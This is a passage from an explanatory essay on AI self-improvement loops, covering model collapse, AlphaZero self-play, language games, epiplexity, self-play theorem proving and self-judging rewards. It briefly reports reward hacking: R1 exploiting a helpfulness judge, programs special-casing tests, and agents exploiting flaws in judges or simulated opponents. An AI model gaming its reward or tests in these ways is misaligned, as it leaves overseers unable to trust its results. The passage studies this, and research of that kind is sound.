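W → D → M₀ → S → M₁.

The new model learns about the world only from the old model's text, so it cannot recover anything the old model missed or got wrong.

Mutual information makes this precise. It measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

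I(U; V) = Σ p(u, v) log₂ [ p(u, v) / (p(u) p(v)) ],

where the sum runs over every pair of values u and v, and the result is in bits. It is zero when U and V are independent. The data processing inequality covers any chain U → V → Z in which Z depends on U only through V:

I(U; Z) ≤ I(U; V).

For the two models, this gives I(W; M₁) ≤ I(W; M₀).

Suppose two candidates were equally likely to win an election, and a model names the winner correctly with probability 90%. Learning the actual result gives 1 bit of information, while the model's answer gives 0.53 bits. If a new model copies the old one's answer correctly 90% of the time, it names the winner correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and its answer gives only 0.32 bits. A perfect copy would keep all 0.53 bits, but no processing of the old model's answer could produce more. Adding random noise does not help, because noise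 independent of the election contains no information about it.

### Model collapse

The inequality allows a loop to keep its information indefinitely, but in practice some is lost each time a model learns from a finite sample of another model's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call the result model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). The models first lose rare cases, then converge on a distribution that looks little like the original and is often much narrower.

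If a model would use a word once, on average, in a new training corpus, there is about a 37% chance that the corpus does not contain it. If the next model then gives the word zero probability, the word can never return. Repeated for long enough, this process leaves a single word. Shumailov and colleagues identify two other errors that can build up besides this sampling error. A network may be unable to represent the true distribution exactly, and training may not find the best fit.

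They tested this by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. The model wrote a continuation for every 64-token passage, and each later generation trained on the continuations from the one before. The researchers reported a loss of performance of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" when later generations trained on none of the original text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so lower is better. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly. Part of the narrowing may come from beam search, which the models used to generate the text. It looks for highly probable continuations, so it leaves out rare ones even before any sampling error.

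### Refitting a bell curve

The loss is easiest to follow with a bell curve. Draw n samples from it, fit a new curve to them, discard the samples, draw n more from the new curve, and repeat. Maximum likelihood fitting chooses the curve that makes the samples most probable, and its variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is too low on average:

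E[σ²ₜ₊₁] = (1 − 1/n) E[σ²ₜ].

With 100 samples, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each generation. After 100 generations, it is about 37% of the original (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias but does not prevent collapse, and Shumailov and colleagues prove their theorem for this corrected estimate. The expected variance stays constant, but the variance in any single run goes to zero with probability 1 because the errors multiply. For example, a quantity that rises by 50% and then falls by 50% ends at 75% of its starting value, although the average change is zero. A few runs become very wide and keep the average constant while the rest shrink. Under maximum likelihood, the bias and the multiplying errors both reduce the variance, so a typical run keeps only about 13% of it after 100 generations, compared with an average of 37%.

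*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples per generation. With a million samples per generation, the expected variance would take a million generations to fall to 37% of its initial value. The paper also shows that a word that occurs λ times in the original corpus survives k generations with probability at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). For a word with 100 occurrences, that is at least 63% after 100 generations. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), the variance survives only if the sample size keeps growing faster than linearly from one generation to the next.

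*Position* (2025), a paper on what "model collapse" means, estimates the time to total collapse in a similarly simple setting and concludes that total collapse poses virtually no present threat. But rare cases can disappear much sooner, and they may matter more to a system meant to make discoveries.

### Keeping the original data

These results are for the case where each generation's data replace the previous generation's. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the data accumulate instead. They trained small Transformers, with 9 to 125 million weights, on 470 million tokens of children's stories. When each new model trained only on stories by its predecessor, the test loss rose with each generation. When it trained on the original stories plus everything written since, the loss stayed level or fell. Models that trained on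 a growing but entirely synthetic collection still got worse, though more slowly, so the extra volume alone does not explain the difference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data in this experiment came from outside the loop but not from people.

For linear regression, the error has an exact formula. Let c be the expected error of the first model, which trains on real data alone. After n generations, the expected error is:

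| How the loop uses data | Error after n generations | Error after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| New synthetic data replace old data | c × n | 100c |
| As above, but each synthetic dataset is larger than the last | c × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) | about 5.2c |
| Synthetic data accumulate alongside real data | c × (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n²) | about 1.6c |

Generation i supplies only 1/i of the accumulated data, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. Over all generations, these terms add up to no more than π²/6, or about 1.64.

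An accumulating loop keeps its error bounded but does not improve, ending with up to 64% more error than the first model. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) similarly describes accumulation as producing a worse final model than training on real data alone. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues experimented with images of faces, the error kept rising slowly even with accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared.

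Still, a loop that keeps its original data is closed in the strict sense, because those data went in at the start. Closing a loop therefore does not automatically cause degeneration. Keeping the data also loosens the limit set by the data processing inequality, because later models can learn anything the data contain, including what the first model missed.

### The dispute over small amounts of synthetic data

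Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that mixing in real data is not enough. They consider a single model trained on a fixed mixture of real and synthetic data, and ask what happens as the dataset grows. With real data alone, the error in their regression model falls towards zero. With a synthetic share p, it levels off at about

p² × Δ,

where Δ measures the mismatch between the synthetic and real data. By this formula, even 1% of synthetic data eventually stops a larger dataset from helping. But the remaining error is small, at one ten-thousandth of the mismatch for a 1% share and a quarter of it for a 50% share. The theory also predicts that larger models can suffer more, up to a certain size.

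This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result because the two groups define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that grows without limit over the generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues mean an error that stops falling as the dataset grows.

Later experiments suggest that the kind of synthetic data matters as much as the amount. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a large study of a single round of training, found that most of the benefit came from rephrased versions of existing text. Newly generated textbook-style material often made models worse, even when most of the mixture was natural text. Average scores can also hide losses in particular skills. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that training an 8-billion-weight Llama model on accumulated synthetic data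 could strengthen skills it already had while weakening those it had barely learned. Researchers still disagree about the risk of collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable without real data and possible even when only a small share of the data is synthetic.

### Zenil's theorem

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, extends these results into a general argument against self-improvement by increasingly autonomous models. Generation t + 1 trains on the mixture

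P′ₜ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ,

where P is the true distribution, Qₜ is the current model's distribution and αₜ is the share of signal from outside. The argument has four premises:

- Training makes the new model match P′ₜ as closely as possible, measured by KL divergence, as in next-token prediction.
- The rest of the mixture consists of samples from the current model.
- Each generation sees a finite sample, so it makes some error.
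- The outside share αₜ tends to zero as the system becomes more autonomous.

When the outside share is exactly zero, the proof resembles the case of the vanishing word. A finite sample misses rare events, so refitting lowers the entropy on average, and the distribution shrinks towards one or a few outcomes. When the share only approaches zero, the proof follows the mean μₜ of the model's distribution:

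μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + αₜ(μ_P − μₜ) + ξₜ.

Here μ_P is the true mean and ξₜ is the error added in that generation. The middle term pulls the model's mean back towards the true mean. If the outside share stays at 10%, the variance of the model's mean settles at about 5.3 times that of a single generation's error, and if it stays at 1%, at about 50 times. At zero, nothing pulls the mean back, so it follows a random walk, and after 1,000 generations its variance is 1,000 times that of a single generation's error. Zenil also proves that if the outside share stays above some positive level, an ideal model that can fit any distribution exactly converges to the true distribution.

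Even if the share of outside data falls toward zero, a model need not degenerate unless the other premises also hold. Gerstgrasser and colleagues study a loop that accumulates data but receives no new real data. The real share after n generations is 1/n, yet the error stays bounded. This loop violates the premise that all synthetic data come from the current model, and the noise added by each generation has less effect as the dataset grows. The entropy proof also assumes that a model fits its sample closely enough to give zero probability to anything missing from it. Language models give every token some probability, so they do not necessarily forget a word as soon as it is missing from a sample.

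A loop with a checker breaks other premises. Zenil's definition of outside signal includes "outputs validated by an external verifier", so the outside share need not vanish in a system such as Absolute Zero, which checks answers with a Python interpreter. Selection also changes the distribution that training aims at. Zenil writes this as

P_w(x) = w(x)P(x) / Z,

where w(x) is the weight given to example x and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A model that fits the selected data perfectly reproduces P_w instead of P. The same formula works for a model's own samples. In filtering of the kind STaR uses, w is 1 for answers that pass the check and 0 for the rest. A model that passes on 20% of its attempts at a problem would then pass every time after a perfect fit to the answers kept.

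Zenil accepts that the theorems do not cover loops anchored to fixed rules or an external test, but doubts that such loops extend to open-ended tasks, which have no perfect checker. A learned judge can degrade along with the model, and the model can learn to exploit a simple rule, much as R1 learned to exploit DeepSeek's helpfulness judge.

### Loops that rise and then fall

A checker does not guarantee steady progress either. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes models that trained on their own programs with an automatic grader. In a pilot with a single 20-step run, the share of problems that Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, solved on a single try rose from zero to 32.8% at around step 15, then fell back to zero. The grader supplied outside signal throughout, so Zenil's theorem cannot explain the fall. The researchers do not claim that all such loops behave this way.

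A loop without a checker is closer to Zenil's conditions. In R-Zero, a proposer writes questions and a solver trains on them, using its own most common answer in place of a correct one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran it for 15 rounds with the base model Qwen3-4B-Base. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measured how much worse it predicted the next round's data. With a perfect fit, this difference is

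KL(new‖old) + H(new) − H(old),

so it is zero when the two rounds have the same distribution. The measure reached zero at round 3. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at round 4 and began to decline at round 9. Wang and colleagues report a similar pattern in five other methods. The measure tracks how new the text is, not whether it is correct, and a batch of random strings would score highly. It can therefore give warning that a loop is repeating itself, but a high value does not mean that the model is learning anything useful.

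### The Mirror Loop experiment

A model can also work in a loop without any training, by repeatedly revising its own answer. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested this with three small standard models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) in 144 sequences of ten rounds, divided between arithmetic, programming, explanation and reflection. In half of the sequences, the model only criticised and rewrote its last answer, while in the other half it also received one outside check at round 3, such as a calculation or a fact check.

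DeVilling measured "informational change" mainly by edit distance, the proportion of the text that differs from the previous round. Without the check, change fell 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds 6 and 7. The drop ranged from 37% for Gemini to 84% for Claude. Accuracy on arithmetic and programming stayed level or fell slightly, so the models were not just settling on correct answers. In the sequences with a check, change rose 28% immediately after the check, from 0.148 to 0.190.

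That increase is in how much the text changed, not in how accurate it was. The experiment had no comparison in which the model received an uninformative message at round 3, so any new input might have caused some of the increase. The finding about accuracy is more useful and agrees with earlier work by Huang and colleagues. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of that work, models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and trying to do so can make answers worse. They add that self-correction keeps some value when a model rechecks explicit requirements.

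DeVilling argues that even a perfect reasoner would face the same limit. That is right for facts the model never learned, but a model can find a mistake in a calculation by repeating it, without new evidence. The experiment also did not include reasoning models, whose training rewards them for catching errors when this leads to a right answer.

### What the results rule out

A strictly closed loop can never contain more information about contingent facts (those that could have been otherwise) than its starting weights and stored data did. For example, no amount of self-training will reveal who won an election held after the loop began. Adding a Python interpreter does not change this, because its output does not depend on who won.

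The collapse theorems show that a model cannot keep its full variety if each generation trains only on a fixed number of unselected samples from the previous one. They do not show that a loop must degenerate if it keeps its original data or selects its outputs with a reliable checker.

A model's test scores can still rise, because sharpening can make its best answers more common without adding any information about the world.

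The inequality also places no useful limit on learning mathematics. Mutual information measures uncertainty about things that could have turned out differently. The thousandth digit of π is fixed, so its mutual information with any model is zero, whether or not the model can work it out. The inequality does not account for the computation needed to find the digit, so it may not apply to a learner with limited computing power.

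## The case that computation can stand in for new data

The rules of chess determine the best move in a position, just as the definition of π determines its thousandth digit, so finding that move takes computation but no observation of the world. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without studying any human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training. Researchers who think a system can keep learning without external data often start from this result.

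### How AlphaZero learns without human games

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network returns a probability p(a) for each move a, and a value v that estimates the result of the game. Its weights start out random, so at first both outputs are useless. Training then repeats these steps:

1. From the current position, the program runs 800 simulations, each following one line of possible moves. It favours moves that it has tried less often, that the network rates as probable and that have led to high values so far. The network evaluates the position at the end of each line. If the game is over there, the rules give the exact result instead.
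2. The program works out q(a), the share of simulations that began with move a, and picks its move according to these shares.
3. The same network plays both sides until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. For the positions in the game, training adjusts the weights θ to lower

 loss = (z − v)² − Σ q(a) ln p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

 where the last term discourages large weights.
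5. The updated network guides the search in later games.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the search runs 200, 560 and 40 simulations on them, which are shares of 25%, 70% and 5%. The middle term of the loss is then 1.09, and it reaches its minimum of 0.75 when the network's probabilities match the shares. After enough training, the network gives the second move the highest probability without any search, and the next search starts from better probabilities.

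The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone because it looks ahead, and some of its lines reach the end of the game, where the score is exact. It also averages over many positions, which cancels some of the network's errors. Once the network can accurately evaluate won positions near the end of a game, searches from slightly earlier positions can use those evaluations, so accurate values spread backwards from the final moves. Human games are unnecessary because the search supplies better moves to imitate. The program also adds noise to the network's move probabilities so that it sometimes tries moves with low probability. A language model trained on its own sampled answers has no comparable way to discover a good answer that it almost never writes.

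AlphaZero trained for chess by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours on 5,000 specialised processors. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10⁴⁷, so those games could have covered only a tiny fraction of them. In 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest, although it examined only 80,000 positions per second while Stockfish examined 70 million. It also found the 12 most common human openings by itself.

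AlphaZero did receive the rules from outside. The rules provided a perfect simulator, which computes the position that follows any move, and an exact score for every finished game. Silver and colleagues also list some smaller human choices, such as a cap on the length of games and an input format suited to the board.

### Schaul's three conditions

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) sets out what a closed system would need to keep improving. The system has no inputs or outputs, but it contains an agent that has both and changes over time. An outside observer measures the agent's performance but cannot send the results back in, so the agent has to learn from a substitute inside the system, such as a reward function or a judge.

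Schaul calls the process self-improvement if performance keeps rising and the agent's outputs affect what it later learns from. If those outputs also return as inputs, he calls it recursive. This sense of "recursive" is weaker than Good's or Yudkowsky's, since the agent need not get better at improving itself. When the inputs and outputs are language, he calls the process Socratic learning.

The first condition is feedback that carries enough information and stays aligned with what the observer wants. Reinforcement learning can correct an agent's behaviour but not its reward, so the agent may learn to exploit a flaw in the reward, and nobody outside the system can step in. The designers therefore have to get the feedback right before the system starts.

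The second is coverage. Because the agent generates its own data, it may stop producing whole kinds of problems that the observer cares about. Good feedback does not prevent this, because a judge that always ranks the better of two answers higher cannot help if the agent never writes the better one.

The third is scale, meaning enough memory and computation. Schaul largely sets this aside because he expects computing power to keep growing, but he adds that learning must be efficient enough to benefit from that growth. Efficiency matters because an exhaustive search of chess, for example, would have perfect feedback and complete coverage, but no foreseeable computer could finish it. AlphaZero succeeded because its network learned from a small sample of positions how to judge the others.

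In late 2024, Schaul argued that no existing method of training language models gave good enough feedback for Socratic learning. The next-token loss is tied to real text, but predicting text well is different from being useful, and the loss gives no guidance beyond the data. Human preferences express what people want, but collecting them requires input from outside the system. A judge trained on those preferences can run inside the system, but it is unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of answer, and the agent can learn to exploit it. The automatic checks used to train DeepSeek's R1, released two months later, avoid most of these faults, but only on tasks with definite answers. Schaul had already allowed that narrow tasks can have well-defined scores.

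Schaul's main example is a closed system that looks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. It contains an agent that reads and writes mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty list of lemmas, or intermediate results. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each verified new proof of a statement in the collection. It can also formulate lemmas, which earn nothing directly but may help with later proofs. He suggests that as the agent proves more, its results eventually reach the hypothesis.

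The checker guarantees that every accepted proof is valid, but not that the agent's lemmas lead towards the hypothesis, so coverage is an assumption in this example. Schaul himself notes that mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem.

For language in general, he proposes that the agent play many "language games". Each is a set of rules, written as code, for how one or more players exchange text, with a numerical score for each player at the end. Debate and negotiation can take this form. A reliable score is easier to design for a narrow game than for everything an observer might want, and a wide variety of games would help with coverage. The agent could also write new games, since the rules are code.

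Something still has to choose which games are worth playing. Schaul calls this a meta-critic and argues that it can be fairly rough, because it judges a whole game after the agent has played it for a while and doesn't have to judge each answer. This makes the alignment problem easier but doesn't remove it. He concedes that the choice of games has no well-defined feedback, and that nobody knows whether a substitute such as the agent's rate of learning would keep the process aligned. His definition of a game is also so broad that it covers any interactive source of data with a usable score. It describes what a solution would look like, but leaves open whether enough good games exist.

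### What a limited learner gains from computation

Schaul's conditions do not resolve the objection that processing data cannot add information about its source, which follows from the data processing inequality. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that the inequality does not capture what matters here because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. They propose epiplexity, a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

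Consider all the programs that can predict the data X within a time limit T. Let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the help of the program's predictions. The epiplexity is the length of the best program, S_T(X) = |P*|. The time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is whatever still looks random to that program.

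For a small example with invented numbers, suppose a learner sees the starting states of some system and has to predict its later states, which take up a million bits. The system follows a simple rule for many steps. Three programs are available:

| Program | Running time | Program length | Bits to record the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every bit as a coin toss | Short | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
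| Recognise recurring patterns | Medium | 20,000 | 600,000 | 620,000 |
| Simulate every step | Long | 500 | 0 | 500 |

A learner with plenty of time simulates every step, so the epiplexity is only 500 bits. A learner that has time to run only the first two programs does best with the patterns, and the same data then have an epiplexity of 20,000 bits. Because it has less time, it must learn structure that the simulation doesn't use.

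Finzi and colleagues explain AlphaZero in the same way. A short program could play perfect chess by examining every continuation, but it would need far too much computation to run. AlphaZero instead uses a network with tens of millions of weights, although the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes. On this account, the computation used in training produced the information in the weights.

They tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and all change at once by a fixed rule. They trained Transformers to take a starting row of 64 cells and predict the row after 48 steps.

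| Rule | New value of a cell | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour's old value | The loss quickly reached its minimum, with little epiplexity |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's old value, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour was 1 | The loss did not fall, and epiplexity was negligible |
| 54 | Its own old value, flipped if either neighbour was 1 | The loss kept falling slowly, with high epiplexity |

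Under rule 15, the 48 flips cancel out and every value moves 48 places along the row, so there is almost nothing to learn. Under rule 30, the outcome looks random to a learner that cannot carry out the steps. Rule 54 produces moving patterns that a network can learn to recognise. In all three cases the starting row fully determines the outcome, so an observer with unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty about it.

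The three rules are equally short and take the same time to run, but only one produced much to learn. Computation can therefore create learnable structure, but a closed loop needs a way to choose the right computations. Cowsik and colleagues train one network to choose the programs that another learns from.

More computing power can also make structure unnecessary. In another experiment with rule 54, some models predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others first wrote out every fourth row. With little compute, the direct models did better by learning patterns. Above a certain amount of compute, the models that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better and their epiplexity dropped, probably because they had learned to simulate the rule. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, similarly notes that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse if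 the learner receives the simulator's code. But the code is little use to a learner without enough compute to run it for long enough, as is the case for AlphaZero with the rules of chess.

Finzi and colleagues prove that a short computation can greatly increase apparent randomness, but they prove much less about structure. They show only that some datasets of n bits have an epiplexity of at least the order of log n, which is about 20 when n is a million. Even this assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The evidence for larger amounts comes from experiments that train networks and measure the area between the loss curve and its final level. This estimate is crude, and a stricter method usually gives values several times smaller, though the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

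High epiplexity also does not guarantee that the structure is useful. In one test, the researchers trained models on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final board, or as the board followed by the moves. The second order had higher epiplexity, and after further training, the models that had learned from it were much better at judging who was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles. Finzi and colleagues stress that the measure ignores what the structure is about, so a model could learn a lot of structure that doesn't help with its task.

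### When a prover and a conjecturer can keep growing

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) examines when a loop of this kind would keep finding new mathematics. Its system has a prover, which writes proofs, and a conjecturer, which proposes theorems. The paper represents all theorems as points in a network and links two theorems if they are about equally hard for every prover of the kind it considers.

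Each round begins by training the prover on theorems with known proofs. The conjecturer moves from each of these to a random neighbour, the prover tries to prove it, and a checker tests the attempts. The newly proved theorems become the training set for the next round. Chen and Li make five assumptions:

- The loop starts with a supply of theorems whose proofs are known, such as school exercises.
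- After training on a set of theorems, the prover succeeds on each try with probability at least p for all but a small share ε of them.
- A prover's success rates on two linked theorems differ by at most p/2.
- The conjecturer can easily list the neighbours of any theorem.
- The network is infinite and well connected. If you add up the links of every theorem in a finite set, the total is at most κ times the number of links that lead out of the set.

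The third assumption keeps the next problem within reach. If p is 50%, the prover succeeds at least 25% of the time on any neighbour of a theorem it has learned, so 16 tries will almost always include a valid proof. The fifth ensures that there are always enough neighbours outside what the prover already knows. Under these assumptions, the number of theorems the prover can prove after t rounds is, with high probability, at least a constant times

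[ (1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)) ]²ᵗ.

This grows exponentially if ε is less than 1/(2κ²).

Suppose the network is an endless tree in which every theorem has three neighbours. Counting each theorem's links separately, a connected set of m theorems has 3m links, of which m + 2 lead out of the set. The ratio of total links to outgoing links stays below 3, so κ = 3 and ε must be below 1/18, or about 5.6%. If ε is 1%, the guaranteed number of theorems grows by 9.9% per round and doubles about every seven rounds. If the theorems instead form a line, only two links lead out of any unbroken stretch, however long, so no value of κ works and the guarantee no longer applies.

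Chen and Li's illustration has this weakness. One theorem might state that some power of 2 leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23, and its proof is the exponent 5, since 2⁵ = 32. A neighbouring theorem has the remainder 18 and the exponent 6. A prover that can prove one can prove the other by adding 1 to the exponent or subtracting 1 from it, so the third and fourth assumptions are plausible. But these theorems form a finite cycle, which violates the fifth. It is not known whether the theorems that interest mathematicians satisfy all five.

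Chen and Li point out that a prover could also keep adding theorems of little value, such as ever more complicated sums. They therefore propose counting the theorems within a few steps of the prover's existing ones, and favouring conjectures that lead to new areas. In an example with four clusters of 1,000 closely related theorems, each theorem is linked to one in each of the other clusters. A random step leaves its cluster only 0.3% of the time, while their improved conjecturer leaves about 75% of the time. The theory still omits two features of real mathematics, because its conjecturer does not adapt to what is difficult for the current prover and cannot combine two theorems to suggest a third.

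### What open-ended language tasks lack

Even in formal mathematics, useful feedback is harder to get than in Go. Two beginners who play each other still produce a winner, so AlphaZero gets informative feedback from its first game, and its opponent improves at the same rate. A weak prover that attempts a hard theorem just fails. Something has to supply theorems of the right difficulty, which is why Chen and Li need a conjecturer and so many assumptions about neighbours. Winning is also the whole aim of a game, whereas a proof checker doesn't distinguish trivial theorems from deep ones.

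Open-ended language tasks lack more:

| Feature | Chess and Go | Formal mathematics | Open-ended language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Exact, from the rules | Exact, from a proof checker | From a judge that can be wrong |
| Consequences of a step | The rules compute them | The proof checker computes them | Often depend on people or events |
| Problems of the right difficulty | An equally strong opponent | A conjecturer has to find them | A proposer has to find them, with no exact measure of difficulty |

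Whether a letter asking a landlord to lower the rent is good depends partly on how the landlord reacts, which no set of rules can determine. A closed system could use a second model to play the landlord, but the model writing the letter might then learn phrases that work only on the simulated landlord. In chess self-play, a win that exploits the opponent's mistakes is still a valid win, and later training can remove those mistakes because the opponent is the same network. The system may never detect the simulated landlord's mistakes, because it gets no replies from real landlords.

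Search is also harder in text, as DeepSeek found when it tried to copy AlphaGo's method. AlphaZero's network encodes chess moves as 4,672 possible outputs, and the rules exclude most of them in any position. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens has about 35 trillion possible three-token continuations.

Language games could supply some of what is missing, including an exact score and an opponent of equal strength. In a negotiation game, for instance, the rules can assign each side points for every possible deal, and the model can play against a copy of itself. A model might become very good at such games by playing millions of them, but its scores would not measure whether it had also become better at negotiating with people, whose preferences do not have point values assigned in advance.

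## Whether a model can judge its own answers

When no program can score an answer exactly, a closed system might have the model judge its own work. This helps only if the model is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Researchers have measured this advantage on several kinds of task. They have also tried substitutes for a judge that need less compute, such as a vote among the model's own answers.

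### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the advantage as the improvement a model would get by keeping only the answers it approves of. Let J(π) be the average quality of the answers that model π produces. A judge scores each answer, and the score sets the answer's weight, as in Zenil's formula for selection. The simplest rule keeps answers that score above some threshold and discards the rest. If π_w is the reweighted model, the generation-verification gap is

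gap = J(π_w) − J(π).

Suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones keeps 32 right and 18 wrong. Accuracy among the accepted answers is 64%, which is 24 percentage points above the original 40%. This gap is zero if the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. A model that trains on the accepted answers and learns to reproduce them perfectly improves by the gap.

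Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models and had each model judge its own. The results depended heavily on the task and the size of the model:

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | Qwen2, 7 billion weights | 29.1% | −0.1 to 0.8 |
| Trivia questions | Qwen2, 72 billion weights | 41.5% | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| 4 × 4 sudoku | Qwen2, 7 billion weights | 2.1% | −0.1 |
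| 4 × 4 sudoku | Qwen2, 72 billion weights | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Judging a trivia answer takes the same knowledge as giving one, so the model's judgement of its own answer adds almost nothing. A sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, but only the largest models could check one reliably enough to benefit. On grade-school mathematics, the smallest models had no gap or a negative one. Among larger models, the gap as a share of the remaining errors grew with pretraining compute, at least with some judging prompts.

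When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models themselves had accepted, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the size of the model. Pass@k also fell at large k, perhaps because the models rejected correct answers they rarely produced. In a separate test with a fixed judge, the gap was smaller for stronger answering models, whose mistakes are harder to spot, so a judge has to improve along with the model it scores.

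Later work on facts seems to contradict the trivia result. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models could tell true statements from false ones before they could supply the answers, and they kept this ability longer when training moved on to other facts. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar gap between judging and answering on real facts with moderate coverage, such as old basketball scores.

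The two studies mostly test different things. Davidson and colleagues show the model a true answer and a false one, while a self-training model has to choose among answers it wrote itself. Recognising the true answer doesn't help if the model never writes it. Their experiments also show a danger for self-judging, because models trained on a changed fact gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct.

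### How far each signal can be trusted

Training can also draw on signals other than the model's opinion. From most to least reliable, the main ones are:

| Signal | What a high score establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof follows from the stated assumptions | The formal statement may not express the intended problem |
| Running code | The program gave the required outputs on the tests | The tests may miss errors, or the program may contain special cases for them |
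| Judge | A model rates the answer highly | The judge may be wrong, and training may find answers that exploit its errors |
| The model's own confidence or agreement | The model often gives this answer, or gives it with high probability | A confident mistake earns as much as a confident correct answer |

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes how each signal changes as the model improves. A proof checker applies the same rules to hard proofs as to easy ones, and a compiler does not get worse as programs become more complex. Confidence comes from the model itself, so it changes with every update and can rise while accuracy falls.

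A model can still judge its own answers well when checking is easy. He et al. trained small Qwen3 models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and used each model's scores of its own solutions as the reward. Accuracy rose much higher than with a reward for confidence. An instruction-tuned model went from just over 60% to over 80%, while a base model of the same size succeeded with only one of two judging prompts. The researchers class this as an external reward because arithmetic settles whether a solution is right. But the reward still came from a model that could get the arithmetic wrong, so the experiment shows how useful a judge can be on a task where checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

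### Rewarding agreement and confidence

The simplest reward without an answer key is a vote. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, sampled 64 answers to each question and set

r(y) = 1 if y gives the most common answer, and 0 otherwise.

They then trained with GRPO on the test questions themselves, without the answer key, treating the most common answer as correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Those gains are weak evidence by themselves, because this model also improved on MATH-500 with random rewards and could complete many of that benchmark's problems from memory. But Llama 3.1 8B, which showed much less sign of memorisation, still rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500.

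Training can make a model more accurate than its original votes. The program counts the votes again at every step, and practice on some problems can improve the model's answers to others. In one run, Zuo and colleagues found that single-try accuracy and the accuracy of the vote rose together.

Confidence can serve as a reward even for tasks with no short answer to vote on. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which rewards a measure called self-certainty:

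r(y) = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ).

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, pₜ is the model's distribution over the next token at position t, and U gives every token equal probability. A related method rewards low entropy:

r(y) = −(1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ).

With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 50% and 50% give a self-certainty of 0 and an entropy of 0.69. Probabilities of 90% and 10% give a self-certainty of 0.51 and an entropy of 0.33. Both methods therefore favour the second case, whether or not the more likely token is right.

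Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from MATH with three rewards. Nothing in this training resembled LiveCodeBench, the programming test.

| Reward | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Known answers | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Vote | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 15.3% |

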